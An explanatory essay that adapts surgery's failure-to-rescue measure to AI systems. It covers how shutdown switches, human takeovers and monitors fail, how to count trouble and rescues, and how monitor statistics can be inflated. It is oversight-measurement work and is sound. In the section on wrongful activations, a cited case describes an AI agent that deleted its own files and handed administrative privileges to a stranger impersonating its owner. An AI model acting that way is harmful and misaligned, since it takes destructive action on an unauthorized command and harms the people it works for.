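# Failure to rescue in AI systems: measuring how often shutdown switches, human takeovers and fallback controllers fail once something has gone wrong

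## How surgery separated complications from rescue

In surgery, failure to rescue means the death of a patient after a complication, such as an infection or a bleed. The failure-to-rescue rate is the share of patients with a complication who die. It differs from the complication rate, which is the share of all patients who develop a complication, and a hospital can do well on one and badly on the other. The same ratio fits AI systems, where it measures how often the shutdown switch, the human standing by or the backup controller does not prevent harm once a system has gotten into trouble. The term has no settled use in AI, so applying it there is a proposal, one that depends on what surgeons learned by measuring the two rates separately.

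### One patient

*Despite Clues, Failed to Rescue* (Ghaferi, 2017) describes a 72-year-old woman who went into hospital for a minor planned procedure on the lining of her uterus. She had heart failure, high blood pressure and kidney disease, but was active and well. She bled slightly more than expected, and a blood test afterwards showed that her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, had fallen from 9.5 to 6.8 grams per decilitre. Staff gave her two units of blood, but no clinician examined her.

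The next morning she had severe abdominal pain, which the team attributed to the operation. Later that day her heart was beating irregularly at 145 beats a minute, and the cardiologists prescribed drugs to slow it and a blood thinner. The following evening she vomited blood. She received fluids, but nobody tested her blood or stopped the blood thinner. At two in the morning she vomited blood again. A doctor ordered urgent tests, but nobody read the results until six, by which time her haemoglobin was 5.8 and her blood pressure 75 over 45. Her heart stopped on the way to intensive care, and she died. Her doctors came to think that her bowel had lost its blood supply, probably because of the irregular heartbeat.

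Her age and weak heart explain much of why she developed a complication, but the reason nobody stopped it over the next two days lies with the hospital. *Failure to Rescue* (Tokareva and Romano, 2025), a primer for the US government's patient-safety network, lists three stages at which a rescue can fail: recognising the complication, passing on what staff know, and acting in time. All three failed in this case: the team misread the pain, nobody read the test results for four hours, and the move to intensive care came too late. Any action along the way that kept her alive would have been a rescue.

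### Three rates

Silber, Williams and colleagues (1992), in *Hospital and patient characteristics associated with death after surgery*, turned this distinction into arithmetic. They studied 5,972 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mostly covers people over 65. Each patient had undergone one of two common planned operations: removal of the gallbladder, or removal of prostate tissue through the urethra. The researchers calculated three rates:

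- the death rate: deaths divided by all patients;
- the complication rate: patients who developed a complication divided by all patients;
- the failure-to-rescue rate: deaths among patients with a complication divided by all patients with a complication.

They then looked for the patient and hospital characteristics associated with each rate. The death rate varied with both, while the complication rate depended mainly on the patients. The failure-to-rescue rate depended more on the hospital and less on how ill patients were on admission. According to Tokareva and Romano, Silber had expected roughly this pattern, hypothesizing that deaths after complications would reflect a hospital's quality better than the complications themselves.

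*Failure to Rescue 30-Day Mortality (risk adjusted)*, a form the measure's developers later submitted to the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of health-care quality, gives more detail. In the 1992 data, failure to rescue varied with whether the anaesthetists held specialist certification and whether the hospital had surgeons in training on its staff. It did not vary with the score for severity of illness on admission. The developers argue that this is because everyone in the denominator already has a complication, so the patients are more alike in how ill they are than surgical patients in general. This is plausible, though the study was small by later standards and covered only two operations. The study was also observational, and hospitals with certified anaesthetists probably differ from those without them in many other ways, so we cannot tell from the 1992 data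 which difference saved lives.

### The identity that links them

The three rates are tied together by definition. Let $N$ be the number of patients, $C$ the number with a recorded complication, $D_C$ the deaths among those, and $D_0$ the deaths among everyone else. Then

$$\frac{D_C + D_0}{N} = \frac{C}{N} \times \frac{D_C}{C} + \frac{D_0}{N}$$

or, in words:

**death rate = complication rate × failure-to-rescue rate + deaths without a recorded complication**

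(with the last term, like the death rate, as a share of all patients).

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 200 develop complications, and 30 of those 200 die. Another 5 patients die with no recorded complication. The complication rate is 20% and the failure-to-rescue rate is 15%. Their product, 3%, is the share of all patients who die after a recorded complication. Adding the 0.5% who die without one gives a death rate of 3.5%.

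Suppose a second hospital also has 1,000 patients and a death rate of 3.5%, but only 100 patients with complications. If 5 of its 35 deaths also occurred without a recorded complication, the other 30 were among those 100 patients, so its failure-to-rescue rate is 30%. Comparing only death rates would show no difference between the two hospitals.

In the National Quality Forum form, the measure's developers ask which of the two hospitals a patient should choose. Their answer depends on where complications come from. If complications mostly reflect how ill the patients were before surgery, the hospital with 200 of them is better, because it kept deaths equally low in a sicker population. If they come from careless surgery, that argument fails, because a better surgeon would not have caused the complications from which patients were rescued. The developers take the first view and acknowledge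 that it is an underlying assumption of the theory. The 1992 results support it for two operations, but it may not hold for other operations or in other fields that borrow the measure.

The measure's developers also make a statistical argument for it. When two hospitals have equal complication rates, comparing failure-to-rescue rates separates them at least as sharply as comparing death rates, though the gain can be slight. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients and 200 complications, and that 20 patients die after a complication in one and 40 in the other. On a standard test, the failure-to-rescue rates of 10% and 20% differ by about 2.8 standard errors. The same deaths divided by all patients give death rates of 2% and 4%, which differ by about 2.6.

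The last term of the identity is easy to overlook because it is usually small in planned surgery. Among 403,679 Medicare patients admitted for general surgery, 95% of deaths followed a recorded complication. Silber's original measure also counted deaths without a recorded complication as failures to rescue, on the assumption that anyone who dies after planned surgery must have had an unrecorded one.

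In emergency care, most deaths can occur without a recorded complication. Holena, Kaufman and colleagues (2017), in *A Metric of Our Own*, examined 89,780 injured patients at trauma centres in Pennsylvania. Of these, 3,889 (4.3%) died, but only 1,080 of the deaths followed a recorded complication. The complication rate was 10.7% and the failure-to-rescue rate was 11.2%, which multiply to a death rate of only 1.2%. Nearly three quarters of the deaths had no recorded complication, and many of these patients died directly of their injuries. Researchers disagree about which complications and deaths to count, and in a population like this one the choice changes the result severalfold.

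### The 2009 comparison

For years after 1992, most work on surgical safety still aimed to prevent complications. *Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery* (Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick, 2009) did more than any other study to change that emphasis. It used the records of 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007, taken from a registry kept by the American College of Surgeons. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, the patients came from more than 150 hospitals and the analysis covered only procedures with a death rate above 1%.

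The researchers ranked the hospitals by death rate, adjusted for their patients' risk, and divided them into five groups. For each group, they worked out how many patients had complications and how many of those with a major complication died. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* (Vetter, Goeddel and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the registry's broad list of major complications, which runs from urinary tract infection to stroke and septic shock.

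| | Highest-mortality hospitals | Lowest-mortality hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate (risk-adjusted) | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| Any complication | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| Major complication | 18.2% | 16.2% |
| Death after a major complication | 21.4% | 12.5% |

Patients at the hospitals with the highest mortality were about twice as likely to die as patients at those with the lowest, but slightly less likely to have a complication of any kind. Among patients who had a major complication, 21.4% died at the highest-mortality hospitals, compared with 12.5% at the lowest-mortality hospitals. NEJM Clinician reports that both groups performed a similar mix of operations, so the mix does not explain the difference.

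The pattern also held among Medicare patients who had one of six major operations in 2005 and 2006, according to figures that Vetter and colleagues cite. Complication rates were 36.4% at the worst hospitals and 32.7% at the best, while failure-to-rescue rates were 16.7% and 6.8%.

Sorting hospitals by deaths exaggerates the contrast, because deaths are also the numerator of the failure-to-rescue rate. A hospital that has more deaths by chance therefore falls into the high-mortality group and has a high failure-to-rescue rate, while its complication rate stays the same. Chance probably accounts for some of the gap between 12.5% and 21.4%, and it is harder to determine how much hospitals really differ after full adjustment. But chance does not explain why complication rates were so similar. If complications were driving the differences in deaths, the hospitals with twice the deaths should have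 had noticeably more complications.

### From preventing complications to responding to them

Before these results, efforts to make surgery safer usually aimed to reduce complications. Hospitals adopted checklists and a pause before the first incision to confirm the plan, and insurers paid bonuses for following preventive routines. These measures all targeted the complication rate, which barely differed between good and bad hospitals.

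Per 1,000 patients, the highest-mortality hospitals in the 2009 figures had 182 major complications and 39 deaths after them. By a rough calculation, lowering their complication rate to that of the best group, with nothing else changed, would have reduced those deaths to about 35. Matching the best group's failure-to-rescue rate instead would have reduced them to about 23, preventing about four times as many deaths.

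Summaries of the study tend to leave out that the same calculation accounts for only some of the deaths. The worst hospitals' death rate of 6.9% is 69 deaths per 1,000 patients, but multiplying their rate of major complications by their rate of failed rescues gives only 39. The other 30 or so would be patients who died without a major complication on record, compared with about 15 at the best hospitals. (The published death rates are adjusted for risk, so the terms need not add up exactly.) The two groups differ by 34 deaths per 1,000 patients. Matching the best group's rescue rate would have removed about 16 of those deaths, a little under half, and matching its complication rate would have removed about 4. Ghaferi and colleagues called for better recognition and treatment of complications in addition to prevention.

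The shift was also practical, because a hospital can change who is on the ward at night but not its patients' age or heart health. In the research that Ghaferi reviews, lower failure-to-rescue rates are associated with more nurses per patient, doctors or senior nurses on site overnight, intensive care run by specialists, and rapid response teams, which ward staff can call to a patient who is getting worse. One estimate in the National Quality Forum form is that raising the share of nurses with a bachelor's degree from 20% to 60% would be associated with 14.2 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with complications.

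These are correlations, and many of the changes are expensive. They can also backfire. Ghaferi describes wards where monitors meant to catch deteriorating patients raise so many false alarms that they distract staff from more important work.

Tokareva and Romano mention a less obvious reason to keep the two rates separate. Several studies have found hospitals with few complications but poor rescue, and others with many complications but good rescue. One conjecture is that staff learn to spot and treat complications by seeing them often. If so, a hospital that prevents complications well can slowly get worse at treating them, and it will not notice if it tracks only its complication rate. The same would apply to any safeguard that people seldom need to use.

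The measure has since become routine. Holena and colleagues counted 5 publications on failure to rescue in 2004 and 72 in 2015. Medicare has adopted a revised version, deaths within 30 days among surgical patients with complications, for the hospital reporting programme that affects payments for fiscal year 2027.

There are three main ways to rescue an AI system when something goes wrong. The first is shutdown, as when an office worker sees an AI agent deleting the wrong files and presses stop. The second is human takeover, as when a driver grabs the wheel because the automatic steering is letting the car drift towards a barrier. The third is a fallback controller, a simpler system that takes over without waiting for a person, such as the backup computer that brings a driverless taxi to the kerb after the main one fails.

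## What counts as trouble, a rescue and a failed rescue

Before a company can count failed rescues of an AI system, it has to decide what counts as trouble, which harm it wants to prevent and how long to wait before recording the outcome. Suppose the company has an AI agent that tidies its shared folders and an engineer on call who can stop it. It might write down these rules:

- Trouble begins when the agent runs a delete command on a folder outside its assignment.
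- The harm is the permanent loss of any company file.
- The clock starts with the delete command and ends seven days later, when the company checks which files are missing.
- A rescue is an intervention after the command that prevents the loss, such as suspending the agent's account and restoring the files from the recycle bin.

More generally, trouble is a state in which serious harm or loss is likely unless someone or something intervenes. The trouble rate is the share of runs in which trouble begins, and

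$$\text{failure-to-rescue rate} = \frac{\text{cases of trouble that end in the named harm}}{\text{all cases of trouble}}$$

The company has to decide what counts as trouble before it knows how each case ended. An engineer who restores the files with two clicks may feel afterwards that nothing was wrong. If 20 of 100 cases of trouble end in lost files, the failed-rescue rate is 20%. If the company excludes 50 easy rescues as trivial, the rate rises to 40%, even though the engineer performed no worse.

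The rule for when trouble begins must also not depend on the fallback's own alarm. If trouble begins only when a monitor raises a flag, the monitor will appear to catch every case, because the ones it missed are never counted. Using the flag is tempting when agents go wrong gradually. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article about halting AI systems, describes agents that drift into violations through a series of sensible-looking steps. In one experiment it cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps in advance. Such flags are useful warnings, but the start of trouble should be defined by a rule that someone can apply to the full log, including runs where the monitor raised no flag.

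### Two systems with equal harm

Suppose two systems each complete 10,000 runs and each cause harm 20 times.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Troubles | 400 | 100 |
| Trouble rate | 4% | 1% |
| Harms | 20 | 20 |
| Failure-to-rescue rate | 5% | 20% |
| Harms if a new setting adds 300 troubles | 35 | 80 |

As with the two hospitals that had equal death rates, counting only harms would hide the difference between A and B. If both systems move to a setting that adds 300 troubles per 10,000 runs, and their failure-to-rescue rates don't change, A will have 35 harms (5% of 700 troubles) and B will have 80 (20% of 400).

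The result depends on how the new setting adds troubles. If it doubles each system's troubles instead of adding the same number to both, A has 800 troubles and B has 200, and both systems cause 40 harms. A's advantage therefore appears when troubles come from outside, such as bad weather or a corrupted database, and affect both systems about equally often. It also depends on the new troubles being no harder to deal with than the old ones, and on the people responding being able to keep up.

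### The four steps of a rescue

The three stages of a hospital rescue, which *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient*, a medical review, credits to Burke and colleagues as "recognize, relay, and react", also apply to machines. It helps to add a fourth, because stopping a machine can leave it in a dangerous condition. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process was holding in check. The steps are then:

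1. notice: a person or device detects the trouble and understands that it is trouble;
2. pass on: the information reaches whoever can act;
3. act: that person or device intervenes in time;
4. reach a safe state: the harm becomes unlikely and stays unlikely with no further action.

An alarm is not enough for the first step. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control room staff received several alarms but mistook them for signs of a familiar fault, and a toxic release killed four workers. Later steps can fail even when the first succeeds. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer*, another review, mentions a study in which staff recognised that patients were getting worse and reported it, but nobody acted promptly.

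The chance of a rescue is the product of the four success rates, provided that each rate covers only the cases that got through the steps before it:

$$P(\text{rescue}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{pass on} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{passed on}) \times P(\text{safe state} \mid \text{acted})$$

Here is a hypothetical fallback that faces 1,000 troubles:

| Step | Cases that reach it | Cases that get through | Success rate |
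|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Pass on | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Act in time | 855 | 684 | 80% |
| Reach a safe state | 684 | 513 | 75% |

In the table, the fallback rescues only 51.3% of the troubles, even though no step fails more than a quarter of the time. Reaching a safe state every time would help most, adding 171 rescues. Noticing every trouble would add 57, because 43 of the 100 newly noticed cases would fail at a later step.

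Multiplying rates from separate routine tests usually makes a system look safer than it is. The stop command may work 99% of the time in routine tests. But if a network fault both disrupts the agent and cuts off the engineer's connection, the command will fail just when the engineer needs it. Because the two failures can have a shared cause, the calculation needs the command's success rate during trouble.

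### Rescues, self-corrections and luck

A system can also get out of trouble without its fallback. Suppose that in system A's 400 troubles, the agent notices and undoes its own mistake 280 times, the fallback rescues 80, another 20 pass harmlessly by luck, and 20 end in harm. The failure-to-rescue rate is 5%, but the fallback rescued only 80 of the 120 troubles that the agent didn't undo, so its success rate is two thirds, not 95%.

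Recording self-corrections separately is useful because they rely on the same model that made the mistake. A model that misidentifies the folder it is working in may also miss the error when it checks its work. A fallback with its own source of information is less likely to repeat the error.

Luck matters more in some fields than others. Perez cites an aviation finding that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules always require it. Few of the other 97% can end in a crash, or flying would be far more dangerous than it is. So a low rate of action does not by itself mean a high failure-to-rescue rate. A low failure-to-rescue rate also does not show how much harm the fallback prevented. Measuring that requires comparing similar troubles with and without the fallback.

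### How long a rescue stays possible

A system is in a rescuable state if some available action would still prevent the harm. The time budget runs from the start of trouble to the last moment when such an action exists. All four steps have to fit within it, so a slow alarm leaves less time for the other steps.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has an exact version of the idea. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which a system can avoid failure for all time. If $F$ is the set of failure states and $x(t)$ is the system's state at time $t$, then

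$$\text{viability kernel} = \{x(0) : \text{some control keeps } x(t) \text{ outside } F \text{ for all } t\}$$

Outside the kernel, no control can keep the system from eventually failing. Fraichard and Asama define a related term for robots in *Inevitable collision states*. A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit something whichever path it takes. Calling a state rescuable is a weaker claim than saying it is in the kernel, because it covers only one named harm over a stated period, but the logic is the same.

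A car shows how quickly the budget can shrink. Suppose it travels at speed $v$ towards a wall at distance $d$, and its brakes slow it by $a$ metres per second every second. It needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so the driver can wait for

$$t = \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v}$$

before braking. With the wall 50 metres away and $a = 5$, the budget is 4 seconds at 10 metres per second, but only half a second at 20. Doubling the speed cuts the budget to an eighth. The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, and *The region of inevitable collision*, from a text on motion planning, shows the region of hopeless states growing in the same way.

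At the higher speed, a driver who never brakes hits the wall after 2.5 seconds, but the last chance to avoid it passes after 0.5 seconds. The time until harm therefore overstates the time available for a rescue. The time available also depends on which actions are possible. A car that can swerve may have longer than one that can only brake.

Outside simple physics, it is much harder to tell when the last chance has passed. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to find that point for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They define a dead-end as a state in which the patient will die whatever the treatment, and a rescue state as one in which the patient will survive if doctors choose a right treatment at every step. For patients in neither state, treatment changes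 the odds of survival but does not determine the outcome.

The researchers trained neural networks on hospital records to estimate the lowest probability of death still achievable after each treatment. They found that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The networks' estimates also indicated serious decline 4 to 8 hours before the records showed doctors intervening. However, the researchers could not test other treatments on the same patients, so a patient the networks classed as lost might have survived with care that rarely appears in the records.

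The calculation is difficult even for machines with known equations. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that standard methods, which divide the possible states into a grid, can classify unsafe states as safe. An AI agent working in a company's computer systems has no such equations. Its evaluators could instead save a copy of a run in trouble, restart from it repeatedly and intervene a little later each time, until the intervention stops working.

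At least one definition of loss of control in AI safety already includes time. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents at work inside the companies that develop them. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Working from public documents, they ask whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough given how fast agents act. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. That delay might be acceptable for a bad edit that a programmer can reverse the next day, but not for a bank transfer.

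### Three hard cases

Perez discusses three accidents, none involving AI, in which the stop itself was simple but the outcome is hard to score.

The first happened at Davis station, near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator, and the steps caught his clothing, pulling his shirt tight around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two briefly pulled at him, but none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

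If the named harm is death, this is a failed rescue, even though the button did not malfunction. The button was needed once the escalator trapped him, whether or not anybody pressed it. A count of activations alone would miss such cases, which may be common. Perez found no stop of any kind in roughly 80% of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm.

Whether a rescue counts as successful also depends on how long the follow-up lasts. At 5:21 McCluskey was alive and the escalator had stopped, so a record that ended then would show a successful rescue, while the 30-day limit that Medicare uses for surgery would include his death. It is unclear how early someone would have had to press the button to save him, and the medical examiner had not yet ruled on the cause of death when Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reported on a vigil for him.

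At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, people did stop the machine. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town and set seven hand brakes. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, holding the train with hand brakes alone would have required at least 17. Air brakes supplied the rest of the force, and they needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure.

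That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions required, and the fire went out. They discussed the train's condition with the rail traffic controller and left. With no locomotive running, air slowly leaked from the brakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the train began to roll about 59 minutes after the crews had left it shut down and unattended. It derailed near the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

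This rescue succeeded at every step if the named harm is damage from the locomotive fire, but it failed at the last step if the harm is death or a major oil spill, because the train was not in a safe state. The second definition is better, since a stop that replaces one danger with a worse one should not count as a success. For nearly an hour somebody could have set more hand brakes, but nobody recognised the new trouble. Perez points out that a halted AI agent can likewise leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent. A person scoring the stop would have to check for these before recording a rescue.

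In the Holland Park case the danger was smaller than it looked. On 25 August 2013 smoke from a faulty motor entered a London Underground train as it was leaving the station. A passenger pulled the emergency alarm, and the train stopped within seconds. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) reconstructs the next four minutes. When the driver asked over the intercom what was wrong, passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they had said "fight". Nobody had told him that staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell to the control centre.

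The driver left his cab to investigate without making an announcement to the whole train. The doors stayed locked, partly because the front carriage was already in the tunnel. After about 100 seconds passengers began climbing out between the carriages, and around 13 people, including some children, escaped this way. The driver opened the doors just under four minutes after the train had stopped. There was no fire, and nobody reported an injury.

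If trouble means smoke in a carriage and harm means injury, this case counts as trouble without harm. If trouble means an actual fire, there was none, so the alarm was unnecessary, though pulling it was reasonable. If harm means passengers leaving by a dangerous route, the rescue failed. The brakes worked, but the passengers had no sign that anyone was responding, and their attempts to escape created a new danger. Passengers escaped from another train at Clapham Common in 2023, when about 100 of an estimated 500 climbed out, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). Someone who presses stop on an AI agent and sees nothing change might also improvise, for example by cutting power to a server that other systems need.

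### Partial rescues and wrongful activations

In July 2026 the same escalator at Davis station trapped another rider. By then the transit authority had begun a campaign telling people to use the stop buttons, and Perez reports that someone pressed one within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider had a hand injury, which the authority attributed to the fall. This was a rescue if the named harm is death but a failed rescue if it is any injury, even though no stop after the fall could have prevented that injury.

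The simplest way to handle partial rescues is to count the named harm as yes or no in the main rate and record severity separately. Suppose an agent would have deleted 1,000 files, and an engineer stops it after 300. If the named harm is the permanent loss of any file, and the 300 cannot be recovered, the rescue failed. Recording the number lost distinguishes this case from one in which all 1,000 were lost. If the company wants to give partial credit, it should set the levels in advance, such as fewer than 10 files, 10 to 500, and more than 500.

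A wrongful activation is the opposite error, in which the fallback acts when there is no trouble or on the command of someone with no right to give it. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

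These cases need their own rate, calculated as wrongful activations divided by the runs or operating hours without trouble. Adding them to the failure-to-rescue rate would hide what is going wrong. A fallback that halted every run at the first step might prevent nearly all harm, but it would make the system unusable. System A has 9,600 runs without trouble, so wrongly stopping 1% of them would mean 96 needless interruptions. Commands from people without authority also need separate labels, because such a command can arrive during real trouble and happen to prevent harm.

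Reducing one error can increase the other. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

### Similar measures

Engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective device does not do its job when needed. This is close to the failure-to-rescue rate, but engineers often calculate it for the equipment alone. If a shutdown device fails 1% of the time when activated, but the alarm reaches it in only 80% of cases of trouble, it rescues 79.2% of them. Most of the other 20.8% are not rescued because the alarm never reached the device.

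Mean time to recovery, the average time a system takes to return to service after a failure, leaves out the time budget. Suppose nine recoveries take one minute each and a tenth takes an hour. If harm becomes unavoidable after ten minutes, one case in ten ends in harm, even though the mean of 6.9 minutes is within the budget.

Task success after an error measures whether the system finishes its job. By that measure, an agent that deletes the wrong database and then completes its report succeeds, while one that an engineer halts just before the deletion fails, even though the rescue worked. The conditional recovery success rate, a measure for AI agents, is closer to a failure-to-rescue rate because it covers only runs in which something has already gone wrong, but recovery can still mean finishing the task rather than avoiding harm.

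The compliance rate is the share of stop requests that a system obeys. An agent can obey every request and still cause harm if the request comes too late, or if the agent stops but leaves a dangerous process running. Many requests in a test may also arrive while the agent is doing harmless work. Those requests can reveal a defect in the "act" step, but they can't be used to calculate a failure-to-rescue rate because they involve no trouble.

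## Which cases enter the count

A failure-to-rescue rate depends on the list of incidents it is calculated from. Whoever compiles the list can miss incidents, include cases where nothing had gone wrong, or favour incidents that make the fallback look good. Hospitals have had most of these problems, and their records show how much each can change the rate.

### Trouble that nobody recorded

Failure-to-rescue rates usually leave out deaths with no recorded complication. *Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation* (Peacock, Yanni and colleagues, 2021) covers 6,413 patients in England who had emergency surgery for a perforated or infected large bowel. Of the 3,533 patients with a recorded complication, 857 died in hospital, a failure-to-rescue rate of 24.3%. Another 172 patients died in hospital with no recorded complication. Silber's original measure counts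 these as failed rescues too, which gives 1,029 deaths among 3,705 patients, or 27.8%.

As at the Pennsylvania trauma centres, the gap is much wider for injured patients. *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality* (Abe, Komori and colleagues, 2020) covers 184,214 patients from a Japanese trauma registry, of whom 3.7% died. Complications were recorded for 12.7% of the patients, and 10.2% of that group died, or 1.3% of all patients. Only about a third of the deaths therefore followed a recorded complication. The study excluded patients who died within 48 hours of admission, so deaths in the first hours after an injury cannot explain the other two thirds.

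Counting those deaths as Silber does would raise the Japanese rate from 10.2% to 24.6%. The rate was 7.4% at the hospitals with the lowest mortality and 13.6% at those with the highest, so how unrecorded complications are counted affects the rate here more than the difference between low- and high-mortality hospitals does.

Silber's solution probably makes rescue look worse than it is, because it adds patients who died with an unrecorded complication but cannot add those who had one and recovered. An evaluator with an AI system's full logs can do better by searching for missed trouble in a random sample of the runs where none was recorded.

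For example, an agent completes 10,000 runs, and its operator records trouble in 100 of them, 20 of which end in lost files. A later audit finds 10 more losses, all in runs with no recorded trouble. The evaluator then reads the logs of a random sample of 990 of the other 9,900 runs and finds trouble in 10, which suggests that about 100 of the 9,900 had unrecorded trouble.

| Method | Harms | Troubles | Failure-to-rescue rate |
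|---|---|---|---|
| Use recorded troubles only | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Add the 10 unrecorded losses, as Silber would | 30 | 110 | 27% |
| Add all unrecorded troubles, estimated from the sample | 30 | 200 | 15% |

The last figure is the best of the three, but it is rough because the sample has only 10 cases. The number of unrecorded troubles could plausibly be between about 50 and 180, which puts the rate between 11% and 20%. The evaluator should publish that range, along with the number of harms that had no recorded trouble. Some of those harms may have happened too fast for any fallback to help.

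### Looking harder for trouble

An operator that searches more carefully finds more mild cases, and mild cases are easier to rescue. In the English audit, 9.6% of patients with a wound infection died, compared with 39.5% of those with sepsis. A hospital that records 100 complications, 25 of them fatal, has a failure-to-rescue rate of 25%. If its staff start inspecting every wound and find 50 more minor infections in patients who all recover, the rate falls to 16.7%, though just as many people die.

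Published hospital rates fit this pattern, with a smaller share of affected patients dying in studies that counted more complications. *Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined 4.4 million planned surgical admissions in New South Wales, Australia. Using a short list of serious complications, it found one in 1.4% of admissions, and 14.1% of those patients died in hospital. It cites a British study in which the figures were 3.8% and 9.1%, and a study from an Australian teaching hospital in which complications were defined very broadly and the figures were 16.9% and 7%. The patients and hospitals also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

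A good counterargument is that some hospitals document complications more thoroughly than others, so a low complication rate may simply reflect poor records. According to AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety network, this was the technical reason for measuring failure to rescue. Once a complication is on record, the hospital's response to it is "less susceptible to charting bias".

Whether that is true depends on which complications go unrecorded. Let $D$ be the number of patients who die after a complication and $S$ the number who survive one. If staff record a share $a$ of the fatal complications and a share $b$ of the others, then

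$$\text{measured rate} = \frac{aD}{aD + bS}$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, they cancel out, and missing records don't bias the failure-to-rescue rate. Suppose a hospital has 200 complications, 30 of them fatal, for a true rate of 15%. If its staff record half of the fatal complications and half of the others, the measured rate is 15 out of 100, still 15%, although the measured complication rate falls by half. The failure-to-rescue rate is biased when recording depends on how the case ended. If staff record every fatal complication but only half of the others, the measured rate is 30 out of 115, or 26%. This second case seems more realistic, because a death usually prompts someone to go back over the notes.

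To compare two AI systems, an evaluator should run the same detector, at the same settings, over the full logs of both. It also helps to record how each problem was found (through a monitor, a user's complaint or a later audit) and how serious it was at the start. The evaluator can then compare the systems on serious problems alone, which even a careless search is likely to find.

### Alarms without trouble

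Suppose an agent gets into trouble 100 times and 20 of those cases end in lost files. Its failure-to-rescue rate is 20%. Its monitor also stops 900 runs in which the agent was doing nothing wrong. If the operator logs every stop without a loss as a rescue, the rate falls to 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, even though the same 20 cases still end in lost files.

Making the monitor more sensitive improves the figure further. With 1,900 wrongful activations, the rate would be 1%, so a buyer comparing two monitors this way would tend to choose the one that interrupts more harmless work. A more sensitive monitor may also notice real trouble sooner, but that benefit would appear as fewer than 20 losses among the same 100 troubles.

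Real rescues are hard to tell from wrongful activations because a stop prevents evaluators from seeing what would have happened next. For an AI agent, they can sometimes find out by loading a copy of the halted run into an isolated environment and letting it continue. They need to repeat this several times because the same model may act differently each time. Where this is impossible, reviewers have to judge from the log, and they will not always be sure.

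Of the 980 stops without a loss in this example, reviewers might classify 60 as rescues and 880 as wrongful, and leave 40 undecided. If all 40 were wrongful, the failure-to-rescue rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If all 40 were rescues, it is 20 out of 120, or 17%. An evaluator should report both figures.

### Competing medical definitions

Medicine has never had one agreed list of complications. Silber's list was long, and 46.8% of the 403,679 Medicare patients assessed with the National Quality Forum version had a complication. Needleman and colleagues later cut the list to six complications that depend heavily on nursing, such as pneumonia and cardiac arrest. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, then added kidney failure and adjusted several definitions to focus on deaths that good care could probably have prevented. Its version is called Patient Safety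 Indicator 04 (PSI 04).

The short lists leave out deaths for which a hospital may bear little blame, but they also leave out many others. Among the same patients, Needleman's list covered 10.8% of them and 51% of deaths, AHRQ's covered 9.7% of them and 58.5% of deaths, and Silber's covered 95% of deaths.

Short lists also leave fewer cases to count. The 403,679 patients were spread over 1,467 hospitals, about 275 each. An average hospital would have had 129 patients with a complication on Silber's list but only 27 with one on AHRQ's. Even the long list gave noisy results. When the developers tested it by splitting the data in half, its reliability was 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

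Medicare has replaced PSI 04 with its 30-day measure, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital IQR Program* (2024). Norwood's *FTR measure flow* (2026) is a flow chart that shows which patients the 30-day measure covers.

| | Original measure | PSI 04 | 30-day Medicare measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 18 to 90; general, orthopaedic or vascular surgery | Surgical patients aged 18 to 89 | Medicare patients aged 18 to 89; general, orthopaedic or cardiovascular surgery |
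| Complications | Long list | Short list of serious, treatable ones | Documented complications on Medicare's list |
| Which deaths count | Within 30 days of admission | In hospital | Within 30 days of the first eligible operation |
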